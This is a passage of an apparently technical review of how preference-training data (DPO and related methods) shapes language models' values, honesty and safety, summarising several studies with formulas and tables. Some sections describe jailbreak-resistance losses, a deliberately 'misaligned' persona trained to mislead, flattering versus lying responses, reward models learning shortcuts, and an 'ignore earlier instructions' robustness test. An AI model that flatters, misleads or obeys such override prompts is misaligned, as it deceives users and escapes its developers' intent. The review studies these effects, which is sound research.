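| Both responses fall | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.799 | 0.517 | 0.694 |

The last model has by far the lowest DPO loss, although it is only half as likely as before to give the chosen response and puts almost 80% of its probability on responses in neither set. At the start of training, the loss is four times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected response's probability as to the same change in the chosen response's, and this imbalance grows to 200 times by the last row.

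Pan and colleagues prove that a DPO step does not change the probability of a response that appears in no pair, which seems to rule this out. But their proof lets each response's log-ratio move independently, which is impossible because the probabilities must add up to 1.

Still, the example doesn't show why training would work this way. A real response of several hundred words has a tiny probability, so it has plenty of room to rise before reaching 1. This may happen partly because the two responses share much of their wording, so lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other.

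The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fall in practice, at least under some conditions. Cho and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of a version of UltraFeedback, a deliberately extreme set-up. Under DPO, both probabilities fell, and the rejected response's fell faster. Geng and colleagues saw the same when they paired responses from a 72B model with responses from a 32B or 14B model. Of their 21 datasets, only these two left the model worse than before. They suspect that both responses were so much better than the model's own that training made good behaviour less likely.

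Neither team established what the models wrote instead. The lost probability could move to good paraphrases of the chosen response or to irrelevant text, and Cho and colleagues think irrelevant text is more likely. A model trained on a dataset about honesty might become less likely to lie or to admit ignorance, and more likely to do something nobody examined, such as changing the subject.

Bounded-DPO limits how much the loss can fall through the rejected response alone. Wherever the DPO loss contains the trained model's probability for the rejected response, it substitutes a mixture with the reference model:

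π_mix(y⁻ | x) = λ · π(y⁻ | x) + (1 − λ) · π₀(y⁻ | x)

With λ at 0.5, the mixture never falls below half of the reference model's probability, so reducing the rejected response's probability to zero adds at most β · log 2 to the margin. Cho and colleagues prove that, with a single pair and a loss that never rises during training, the chosen response keeps at least 1 − λ of its original probability. In the example this minimum is 0.2, which is why the last row of the table brings no improvement under Bounded-DPO.

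An older remedy adds the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss. But with common settings, the added term pushes up the chosen response's probability at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, and in Cho and colleagues' test it moved the model far from its reference. On IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, Bounded-DPO scored 27.15 with the half-billion-parameter model, compared with 25.25 for DPO and 25.95 for DPO with the SFT loss. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Bounded-DPO scored 74.28, DPO 72.73, and DPO with the SFT loss 73.53. Bounded-DPO also solved 29.95% of school mathematics problems, compared with 27.45% for DPO.

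These gains are small, and each comes from a single training run. With 541 prompts and an accuracy of about 20%, sampling error alone is about 1.7 points. The evidence that Bounded-DPO keeps the chosen response's probability high is stronger than the evidence that doing so improves the model.

### How bad should the rejected response be?

Developers often sample several responses from the model they are training, score them with a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) raised the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200. The trained models generally stopped improving or became worse, even though more samples should give better chosen responses.

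To find out which pairs work best, the researchers sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their rewards. From each set they took the highest-scoring response, the lowest-scoring one, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These seven responses can form 21 pairs. The researchers trained a separate model on each type of pair, starting from four versions of Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for a total of 84 trained models.

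The best rejected response was generally at μ − 2σ, not the lowest-scoring one. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ gave an AlpacaEval 2 score of 48.18%, about 3 points more than the usual method. A small gap was much worse than an extreme one. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ gave only 34.63%. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best models, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of possible overfitting. The model may also learn little from rejected responses that are very easy to recognise as bad.

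The exact figure of two standard deviations is less certain than the general pattern. When there are too few samples to estimate the distribution, Xiao and colleagues recommend using the lowest-scoring of five random responses as the rejected response, in place of one at μ − 2σ. But in a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, while the lowest of 200 is about 2.7 below it.

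Choosing the best of 400 responses and rejecting the worst of five nevertheless gave a score of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for the best and worst of 400. But an earlier team had reported 48.2% with the best and worst of five, so most of the benefit came from avoiding extreme rejected responses. The result is also consistent with Pan and colleagues' success with the "worst" response, which was the worst of five.

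Using several rejected responses per prompt might make training depend less on any single failure. Suppose a developer pairs one chosen response with k rejected ones and gives each pair a weight of 1/k. At the first DPO step, the chosen response receives the full upward push, while each rejected response receives only 1/k of the downward push. A habit that appears in only one rejected response therefore has little effect, but a habit they all share has as much effect as it would with a single rejected response.

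None of these studies tests this directly. Cho and colleagues left prompts with several pairs to future work, and Xiao and colleagues trained each model on only one type of pair. The closest test is Pan and colleagues' experiment in which the model kept writing new rejected responses. The results barely differed from those of SFT, but the experiment changed both the source and the number of rejected responses.

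### Better answers and worse values

All four teams study general quality, as measured by reward models, judges, model size or standard benchmarks. None trained on pairs written to contrast a value such as honesty, so we can't tell from their results how honest a chosen response must be or how dishonest a rejected one should be. General quality and values can also move in opposite directions. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their pairs with pairs that included the model's own responses, the model's AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, but its TruthfulQA score fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

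Geng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on values. They tested how well their models resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Tülu-3-8B-SFT scored 90.1 before preference training.

| Source of chosen over rejected responses | Chosen source's own score | Rejected source's own score | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
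| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |

The pairs in the first row gave the best overall results but lowered jailbreak resistance the most. Geng and colleagues suggest that the 3B model, though better on average, is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so the pairs favored responses from the less resistant model. The Llama pairs complicate this explanation, because their chosen responses came from the more resistant model and the jailbreak resistance score still fell. The official Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1. All these datasets use nearly the same prompts, and Geng and colleagues suspect that few of them produce a useful difference in safety between the chosen and rejected responses.

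For a developer who wants to teach honesty, this implies at most that an imperfect chosen response may be good enough if it is clearly more honest than the rejected one. A response with a higher overall score is not necessarily more honest, so the developer has to compare the two responses on honesty specifically, using prompts that an honest and a dishonest model would answer differently.

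## Do common preference datasets contrast values at all?

Many developers train on ready-made preference data instead of writing pairs about a value they have chosen, so what their models learn about values depends on the contrasts in that data. To look for such contrasts in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, Bhatia and colleagues selected the entries closest in meaning to their 550 questions of judgement. They estimated each response's probabilities of support, neutral and oppose, as they did for models' answers, then measured each pair's value gap as the distance between the two responses' probabilities.

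For example, if the chosen response has probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the rejected one has 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the gap is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. The gap is largest, at about 1.41, when one response clearly supports a value and the other clearly opposes it. In both datasets, most pairs had a very small gap.

Models may still learn values from these data, because the measurement covers only stances on 11 contested topics. An HH-RLHF pair that contrasts a refusal with instructions for a crime can teach a model something about harm even if neither response takes a position on immigration. The distance also doesn't indicate which side the chosen response takes. If the chosen response supports immigration in half of the pairs and opposes it in the other half, every pair has a large distance, but the effects on the model's stance roughly cancel.

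### What training on standard data changes

Bhatia and colleagues also measured how much the probability of each stance in models' answers changed over a stage of training. They took their questions from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts about values, written by people in 75 countries. A second classifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 93% of 25,000 answers.

Supervised fine-tuning caused large, rapid changes. When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, neutral answers about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and answers, raised support by 0.15. These changes matched the data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat entries were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets were built to teach models to follow instructions,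 not to hold political views. Bhatia and colleagues say that a 2026 forum post by Engels, Conmy and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, found a similar pattern for safety.

They then trained the fine-tuned models on 60,908 pairs from each preference dataset, using three methods. One was DPO. Another was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for reinforcement learning with a reward model. The third, SimPO, has no reference model. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) and requires the chosen response to win by a target amount γ:

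SimPO loss = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) · log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) · log π(y⁻ | x) − γ )

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on these datasets changes stances little or not at all. This fits their results on abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13 after training on UltraFeedback. It fits their results on climate action less well, where support rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO.

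Neutral answers became less common in all nine combinations of method and topic that the paper lists for UltraFeedback. This may be because the models refused less. Most of the neutral WildChat entries that the researchers examined were refusals, while UltraFeedback rewards helpful answers. A model that stops refusing to discuss climate policy will often support it, which the classifier will record as a change in values. The researchers did not test this explanation. If it is correct, training on pairs that differ in helpfulness can change measured stances even when the pairs hardly differ in stance.

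### Training on arguments for and against

To find out whether the small changes came from the data or from the training methods, Bhatia and colleagues used their pairs of arguments for and against a position. Most of these pairs have a large value gap. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote both sides for 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF.

The table shows how the Llama model's stance on immigration changed. The paper implies but does not state that the UltraFeedback rows are for this model.

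| Training pairs | Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | PPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| UltraFeedback | DPO | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| UltraFeedback | SimPO | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Support chosen | PPO | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Support chosen | DPO | +0.53 | −0.51 | −0.02 |
| Support chosen | SimPO | +0.15 | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| Oppose chosen | PPO | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.08 |
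| Oppose chosen | DPO | −0.06 | −0.40 | +0.46 |
| Oppose chosen | SimPO | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.02 |

The DPO rows are the best evidence that the value gap matters. The supporting pairs raised support by 0.53, while UltraFeedback raised it by 0.02 with more than six times as many pairs. However, every supporting pair concerns one of the 11 topics, but most UltraFeedback pairs do not. Training on the same 9,453 prompts with their original responses would have separated the effect of the value gap from that of the subject matter.

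The pairs also differ in more than stance. One prompt asks what people can do to fight climate change. The supporting response lists strategies, while the opposing one warns about the economic cost of such policies. Only the first answers the question, so a model trained to prefer the second might also learn to challenge a question's premise.

The paper's main text describes the 0.46 as a rise in support, but its full results list it as a rise in opposition. The direction matters because the researchers argue that DPO strengthens a stance the model already leans towards and moves it only partway towards the opposite one. Averaged over all 11 topics, the Llama model moved by 0.42 towards support and 0.49 towards opposition, while Qwen3-4B moved by 0.44 towards support and 0.23 towards opposition. Of these two models, only Qwen3-4B clearly shows the asymmetry, although a model that already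 supports a position has less room to move towards it.

The paper also reports that a smaller β keeps a DPO-trained model closer to its reference, and that an experiment confirmed this. In the usual reading of DPO, a smaller β allows more movement because it weakens the penalty for leaving the reference model. To reach a margin of 2, the two log-ratios must differ by 20 when β is 0.1, but only by 4 when β is 0.5. A short training run could still show the effect the paper reports, since β also scales the gradient, but many optimisers adjust their step sizes automatically and would largely cancel this out.

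The comparison between methods is less reliable than the comparison between datasets. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes under PPO to its penalty for moving away from the reference model, and those under SimPO to its target margin. But their learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO. PPO and SimPO also raised support for immigration more with UltraFeedback than with the pairs written to favor immigration, so a larger value gap did not always produce a larger change.

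In models that started from Alpaca, PPO increased opposition to immigration by 0.37, compared with 0.26 for DPO. This would contradict the claim that PPO preserves earlier values, but the paper reports identical changes for a Llama and a Qwen model in this condition, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error.

### When the pairs favour both sides

In Bhatia and colleagues' test, every label favoured the same side. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the labels are mixed. They used multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans, choosing those on which two groups' most common answers differed. One set of 200 questions separated Democrats from Republicans, and other sets separated people by education or religion.

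They trained on half of the questions, each in 25 different wordings, and kept the other half for testing. Each DPO pair contained the most common answer of each group, so every pair contrasted two opinions. The researchers varied only the share of pairs in which the Democratic answer was chosen, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

The researchers scored models by which numbered option they picked, so a preference for longer or warmer replies can't explain the results. Models could still rely on an option's position rather than its content when answering new questions, if one group's answers tended to come earlier in the list.

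Liu and colleagues compared five sequences of training on three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some sequences included group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a question (eight in this study) and learns to favour those that score above their average. For each model, they calculated how often its answers matched those of one group of people, leaving out answers that matched neither group. If 60% of the training data favours Democratic answers and the model's answers match Democrats' 75% of the time, the model has amplified the imbalance by 15 points. The table averages the results over the three models and three ways of dividing people.

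| Training sequence | Amplification on reworded training questions | Amplification on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

Agreement can't exceed 100%, so the highest possible average is 25 points. SFT followed by DPO reached about two thirds of that. On new questions, the models still moved towards the group the data favoured, but by less than the imbalance in the data.

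Part of the amplification comes from the scoring. A model that gave the majority answer a 60% probability on every question, then always picked its most likely option, would agree with the majority every time. Comparing the models' full probabilities with the groups' actual answers reduced the measured amplification for all five sequences, most of all for SFT, but did not eliminate it. It largely disappeared when the models reasoned in writing before answering.

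The most common answer is also a crude summary of a group's opinion. On many of the questions, Democrats and Republicans gave similar ranges of answers even though their most common answers differed.

### Why balanced pairs leave an earlier preference in place

One might expect a balanced set of pairs to make a biased model neutral. The DPO loss gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, and A is the chosen one in a share p of the pairs. The average loss is

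−p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m)

where m is the margin of A over B. This is lowest when σ(m) = p, which means that m = log( p / (1 − p) ). Since m is β times the change in the log-odds of A over B, training would end at

new odds of A over B = old odds · ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

When p is 50%, the multiplier is 1 and the model keeps whatever preference it had. When p is 60% and β is 0.1, the value Liu and colleagues used, the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that gave answer A half the time before training would then give it 98% of the time. The formula therefore predicts that training amplifies a small majority but preserves an earlier preference when the data are evenly split.

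SFT loss, by contrast, is lowest when the model gives A with probability p, whatever the model did before. A second round of SFT on balanced data should therefore remove an earlier preference.

The experiments broadly match these predictions. Liu and colleagues first used SFT to give 11 copies of Llama-3.1-8B different political leanings, then trained each copy further on different mixtures of Republican and Democratic answers, using either SFT or DPO. With SFT, every copy became neutral at some mixture containing between 40% and 60% Democratic answers. With DPO on a balanced mixture, the copies' leanings changed little. The copy first trained only on Republican answers still favoured them when 60% of the DPO pairs favoured Democratic ones. It became roughly neutral at 70% and favoured Democratic answers from 80%.

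SFT used a learning rate 40 times that of DPO, which probably exaggerates the difference between them. But DPO could still reverse the model's preference when enough pairs favoured the other side, so its lower learning rate does not fully explain the difference. The formula also describes the end point of training, which a short run may not reach. When 60% of pairs favoured Democratic answers, a Llama model that started out neutral agreed with Democrats 75% of the time, well short of the limit.

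A dataset can also be balanced overall without being balanced on each question. A question with 25 wordings can't be split evenly, and if 14 pairs favour A and 11 favour B, the formula multiplies the odds of A by 11. This may help explain why models trained on a balanced mixture were far more confident after DPO than after SFT. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average confidence was about 0.7 after DPO and below 0.25 after SFT.

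Two models with the same final preference can also respond differently to later pressure, which a test of their final answers would not reveal. When a prompt told models to ignore earlier instructions and pick the other party's answer, models that had begun neutral and then become Democratic switched on 39% of the relevant questions, compared with 2% for those that had begun Republican and then become Democratic. But when the researchers halved the last stage's change to the models' parameters, the models that had begun neutral switched on 13% and those that had begun Republican switched on 59%.

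GRPO was less effective than DPO at shifting the copy trained only on Republican answers. The copy kept favouring those answers even when GRPO rewarded only Democratic ones. A likely reason is that the model almost never wrote a Democratic answer, so all eight of its answers usually received the same score and gave it nothing to learn from.

### Preferences that people have no way to express

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who compare responses face a similar limit, because they can choose only from the responses they are shown. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, both groups have to pick a secular reply, and the data won't show their disagreement no matter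 how many people are asked.

To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. For most prompts, the prepared responses differed along one of two dimensions used in research on values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from concern with economic and physical security ("survival") to individual self-expression. Each person saw 20 prompts and chose among four responses to each: one from each end of a dimension, a balanced one, and a standard reply from a Llama model.

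People's choices varied widely in every country, with the average person near the middle. Twenty-one language models then answered the same prompts freely. In English, nearly all of their scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people had scores at least as secular and self-expressive as the models' lowest.

Some of the variation among people is probably noise. If the prompts were split evenly between the two dimensions, each person judged only about seven on each, and someone choosing at random among the three prepared responses would get a score with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. This noise does not explain why all 21 models leaned the same way. The judge that classified the models' answers was right 80% to 91% of the time on the prepared responses, and its errors are unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern by chance.

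Developers usually get different responses by sampling repeatedly from a model, using a setting called temperature to control the randomness. Zhang and colleagues found that only 15% of sets of four responses made this way included a traditional response, and 30% included a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, since more random word choices need not express more varied values.

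They instead have one model write all four responses together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one from 30% to 53%, although the instruction names neither value. Many sets still lacked one or the other.

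Zhang and colleagues also tried to steer models towards each end of the two dimensions using prompts, SFT, DPO and GRPO. All four methods worked poorly when the responses came from ordinary sampling, even from the 21 models behind PRISM's original responses, but much better when a single model had written the responses to be diverse. The researchers then generated responses this way to build *Community Alignment*, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries.

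This suggests that a developer who wants to teach a value should check that some candidate responses express it before paying anyone to compare them. Otherwise, annotators can't favour it. Using a single model to write all the candidates removes differences in style between models, but instructing it to represent diverse values may still vary the tone along with the values.

### Can values pass through neutral text?

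Searching for opposing stances can miss another way that data affect values. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of Llama models towards opposite groups, then had each model answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, covering common sense, school and professional subjects, and arithmetic. They then used SFT to train smaller models on the answers, with none of the survey questions in the training data.

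The smaller student models picked up some of their teachers' leanings. Students trained on answers from a teacher that favoured one group agreed with that group more than students of the opposite teacher did. This held for every training sequence, test set, type of group and student model in the study, including students from other model families. It also held for the survey questions that the teachers had never trained on.

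A few of the questions on school and professional subjects might touch on politics, and answers given as option numbers could transmit a habit such as picking the first option. Neither explains the results on arithmetic problems well, where the teachers wrote out their solutions. So some information about a teacher's opinions apparently passes through text that a stance classifier would label neutral, though it is unclear how.

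The experiment used single answers rather than preference pairs. In DPO, a leaning that is equally strong in both responses should largely cancel out. If one model writes the chosen responses and another writes the rejected ones, as in Maiya and colleagues' character training, the leanings may not cancel out. The trained model could then move towards the opinions of the model that wrote the chosen responses, even on arithmetic prompts. Methods that automatically describe what a dataset rewards would detect this only if the difference were visible in the text.

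Liu and colleagues did not test preference pairs of this kind. A direct test would have two models with opposite opinions answer the same neutral prompts. It would then train two copies of a third model on these pairs, one with the first model's answers labeled as chosen and the other with the labels reversed, and compare the two copies on the survey questions.

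## What happens when rejected responses are all alike?

Suppose a developer wants to teach honesty and takes the rejected responses from a model that flatters its users. When a user asks whether their plan for a café will make money, the chosen response points out that the plan leaves out rent, while the rejected one praises the user's vision and promises success. If all the rejected responses mislead through flattery, a model trained on these pairs can fit the labels equally well by learning to be honest or by learning only not to flatter.

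These two rules give different results for a blunt lie, such as "Yes. The costs are complete." The lie contains no flattery, so a model that has learned only to avoid flattery would score it as highly as the truth. The rules also give different results for a warm truth, such as "You've clearly thought hard about this, but the plan leaves out rent."

The log-linear model can put numbers on this. Let honesty be 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and let flattery run from 0 to 3. In every training pair, the chosen response is higher by 1 on honesty and lower by 3 on flattery, so the weight against flattery grows three times as fast as the weight on honesty. When the weights reach −1.5 and 0.5, the scores are:

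| Response | Honesty | Flattery | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truth (chosen in training) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blunt lie | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warm truth | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Flattering lie (rejected in training) | 0 | 3 | −4.5 |

With β at 1, the margin on the training pairs is 5, so the plain truth beats the flattering lie with a probability of more than 99%. The plain truth beats the blunt lie with a probability of only 62%, and the warm truth loses to the blunt lie. Further training on the same pairs increases all these differences in proportion, so the ranking of the responses never changes.

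The outcome again depends on the units. If a unit of flattery were three times as large, the flattering lie would have a flattery value of 1 and the warm truth a value of 1/3. The two weights would then grow equally fast, and the model would rank both truths above the blunt lie. The failure is therefore possible but not certain. A language model may also have a usable representation of honesty before preference training begins, which could make honesty the easier feature to learn.

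Suppose the developer replaces half of the flattering lies with blunt ones. The responses in each new pair differ only in honesty, so these pairs raise only the honesty weight. The flattering pairs soon have large margins and stop contributing much, while the blunt pairs keep raising the honesty weight until the warm truth outranks the blunt lie. But nothing lowers the weight against flattery, because no chosen response is more flattering than the rejected one. Lowering that weight would require pairs in which a warm truth is chosen over a blunt lie.

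A DPO-trained model must also write something in place of the flattery. The example from Cho and colleagues showed that DPO can move probability to responses that are among neither the chosen nor the rejected responses in the data, and here those include blunt lies.

### Finding the odd one out

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) describes a small task in which all the rejected answers have something in common. The task uses 100 foods from each of five categories: desserts, fruits, sauces, vegetables and snacks. Each question shows four items from one category and one from another, and asks which item doesn't fit. When all 1,000 training questions contain four fruits, the rejected answers are always fruits and the chosen answer never is. A reward model can then succeed either by finding the odd item or by giving fruit a low score.

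The researchers trained reward models based on Gemma-2b, a small Google model, on one category at a time and tested them on the other four. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. Accuracy averaged 31.8% across the 20 combinations of training and test category, ranging from 9.1% (trained on fruits, tested on snacks) to 70.8% (trained on vegetables, tested on fruits). Wu and Choudhury describe the results as often no better than chance and suggest that the models had learned "not the source category".

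A model that followed only this rule would do worse than chance. Suppose it has learned "not a fruit" and each test question contains four desserts and one odd item. If the odd item is equally likely to come from any of the four other categories, it is a fruit in a quarter of the questions, and the model gets these wrong because it ranks the fruit last. The other questions contain no fruit, so the model has to guess among the five items. Its expected accuracy is therefore 0.75 × 20%, or 15%, compared with 20% for chance.

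The actual average was twice as high, and only three of the 20 combinations fell below 20%, so most of the models had probably learned something beyond the shortcut. But high accuracy doesn't always show this. The two best results came from transfers between fruits and vegetables, and a model that gives fruit a low score might also give similar foods a low score. Given a list of four vegetables and one dessert, it would then pick the dessert correctly, but only because vegetables are similar to fruit. Without these two combinations, the average is 27.8%.

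The results of a second training method support the idea that the shortcut caused some of the errors. This method gave the reward model unlabelled questions from the test category and trained its internal representations of the two categories to be hard to tell apart, so that it could not easily penalise fruit in particular. Average accuracy rose to 55.9%. Wu and Choudhury did not train a model on several categories at once, so they did not test whether more varied rejected answers help by themselves.

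### Hallucinations added to correct answers

A similar problem occurs in data built for practical use. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models that judge answers to questions about images. One of its three training datasets, POVID, contains rejected answers made by inserting hallucinations (descriptions that don't match the image) into standard answers.

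A reward model trained on POVID ranked 100% of its held-out pairs correctly. On pairs from other datasets, its accuracy fell as low as 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers then trained and tested a version without images, which still ranked 99.5% of the POVID pairs correctly. This version could not check descriptions against images, so it must have used something in the text. Li and colleagues found that the insertions often describe things the question did not ask about, so the model could learn to penalise irrelevant descriptions without checking whether they were true.

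Length explains only a little of this. The chosen answer was longer in 31.5% of POVID pairs, as expected when the rejected answers contain extra material. But when the researchers balanced lengths in the test sets, the accuracy of the models without images fell only slightly.

The other two datasets also contained shortcuts in the text. Models trained and tested on them scored about 85% without images and 87% with images. The pairs in these datasets differ from POVID's in more than how the wrong answers arose, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of using a single kind of failure. It does show that a model can score perfectly on held-out pairs and still be almost unable to judge answers from other sources.

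A developer could make the same mistake with honesty by asking a model to insert one lie into each honest response. The two responses would share most of their wording and look like a counterfactual pair. But if the lie is usually an added sentence, the model trained on these pairs could learn to prefer the response without the extra sentence. It might then miss lies of omission, which make a response shorter.

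### When the author predicts the label

Rejected responses can fail in many ways and still be alike because they share an author. If a different author wrote the chosen responses, authorship becomes a confound.

*More is Less* (2025) examines this problem in safety training. One of its datasets pairs chosen responses from GPT-4o with rejected responses from the model being trained. In another, both responses come from the model being trained, and a reward model ranks them. The analysis suggests that models trained on the first kind of data learned differences in style instead of a better understanding of safety.

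Part of the evidence comes from using a simple linear classifier to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. When the classifier is almost perfectly accurate, models trained on the pairs appear to learn superficial patterns. When it does badly, the pairs may differ too little in safety, or their labels may be inconsistent. High accuracy is a warning sign but not proof of a problem, because a refusal and instructions for a crime are easy to tell apart by their content, whoever wrote them.

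The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two sources of refusals for a small language model's safety training. The developers first paired refusals written by people with the model's own unsafe responses. The human refusals had high perplexity, meaning that the model assigned their wording a low probability. Training on them made the model refuse too often and forget some of what it had learned. The developers then had the model write the refusals itself, guided by a system prompt (a set of standing instructions), and these side effects did not appear.

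This is consistent with provenance being a confound, but the size of the change to the model could also explain it. Making improbable text probable requires a larger change, which could cause forgetting even if the model learns nothing false about which requests to refuse.

### Teaching character with a different author

For character training, Maiya and colleagues also paired responses from a teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, with responses from the student being trained. They did this for 11 personas and three student models. Some personas, such as "sarcastic" and "poetic", are mainly about manner. The "loving" and "flourishing" personas are about values, and a "misaligned" persona gives advice that seems helpful but causes harm.

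For each persona, the researchers wrote a constitution of about ten statements, such as "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". They told the teacher not to mention these statements to the user and made it begin its private reasoning by considering how to express them. The student had no such instructions, so its responses all "failed" in the same way, by sounding like the ordinary assistant it already was.

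After DPO on these pairs, the student wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then trained it on this text with SFT. Because the student had produced the text itself, the teacher's style entered this second stage only through what the student had learned from the pairs.

To test whether the new character lasted, researchers had the original model answer a question in its usual voice and the trained model continue after the request "Tell me more". A classifier then guessed the persona from the continuation. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma after DPO alone. After both training stages, the scores were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95.

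These scores show that the personas are recognisable and persistent, but a classifier can recognise a persona from its tone. Maiya and colleagues say the training changes manner more than content. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama model and five trained versions all refused, each in a different voice.

The sharp rise in agreement between the three models' trait rankings is also hard to interpret. All three learned the loving persona from the same teacher, so some of the agreement may come from the teacher's usual habits. A control could use chosen responses that the teacher wrote without a constitution, but the main experiments did not include one. GLM 4.5 Air also judged which trait each reply expressed, and the researchers acknowledge that model judges may introduce bias and circularity.

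Comparing the personas with each other avoids part of this problem, because the same teacher wrote the chosen responses for all of them. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, the models scored:

| Persona | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before character training | 45.9 | 54.7 | 43.9 |
| Flourishing | 42.9 | 47.9 | 44.5 |
| Loving | 45.4 | 47.4 | 46.6 |
| Misaligned | 34.1 | 35.6 | 35.8 |

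The misaligned persona scored about 11 to 12 points below the loving one on every model. Habits that the teacher shows under every constitution can't explain this gap. The misaligned constitution encourages misleading answers, and the trained models evidently learned some of that content as well as the persona's voice.

Qwen's score fell by about 7 points for both the loving persona and the flourishing persona, which is supposed to tell people hard truths. Maiya and colleagues count only the misaligned persona's losses as notable, but a 7-point fall is several times the standard error. Both personas share the teacher's style and the SFT stage, so either could have caused the fall. A test with the teacher's ordinary responses would help to separate these two explanations.

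### Expert answers against model answers

In a more recent dataset, from *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote the chosen response in 4,899 of 5,386 pairs (91%). The team worked with seven scholars for about a year to collect answers consistent with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. The scholars wrote questions and compared answers from three models side by side. When at least one answer was unacceptable, they wrote or approved a better one.

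The rejected responses came from several models, and most questions have two or three rejected responses, so they are less likely to all share one model's failures or turns of phrase. But always choosing an expert's prose over a model's would still order 91% of the pairs correctly, and guessing on the rest would bring the accuracy to over 95%.

In practice, the line between human and model writing is less clear. Some of the answers counted as human may be lightly edited model text. A language model also corrected the grammar, formatting and style of the finished answers. That editing could make the experts' prose more like the rejected responses, or it could give the chosen responses a common style that the rejected ones lack.

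Sencar and colleagues tested their data by adding it to the training of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Three of the scholars then compared answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written them. After SFT on 2,782 example answers, the scholars clearly preferred the new model, choosing it in 51.3% of judgements and the original in 14.4%. The rest were ties or cases where both failed. When the researchers also added the preference pairs, the scholars preferred the resulting model in 28.0% of judgements and the SFT version in 20.9%. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.166), and the three scholars agreed with each other on this comparison barely more than they would have by judging at random.

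The new pairs made up less than 3% of the roughly 195,000 used for DPO, and SFT may already have taught most of what they contained, so the small DPO gain doesn't show that the model learned the experts' style instead of their principles. The larger SFT gain doesn't establish that the model learned the principles either, because the SFT model's answers averaged 340 words, compared with 152 for the original, and longer answers were more likely to win. Some of the extra length was intended, since the scholars wanted context and an account of disagreements, but the evaluation can't separate these qualities from verbosity.

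### Rejecting typical responses on purpose

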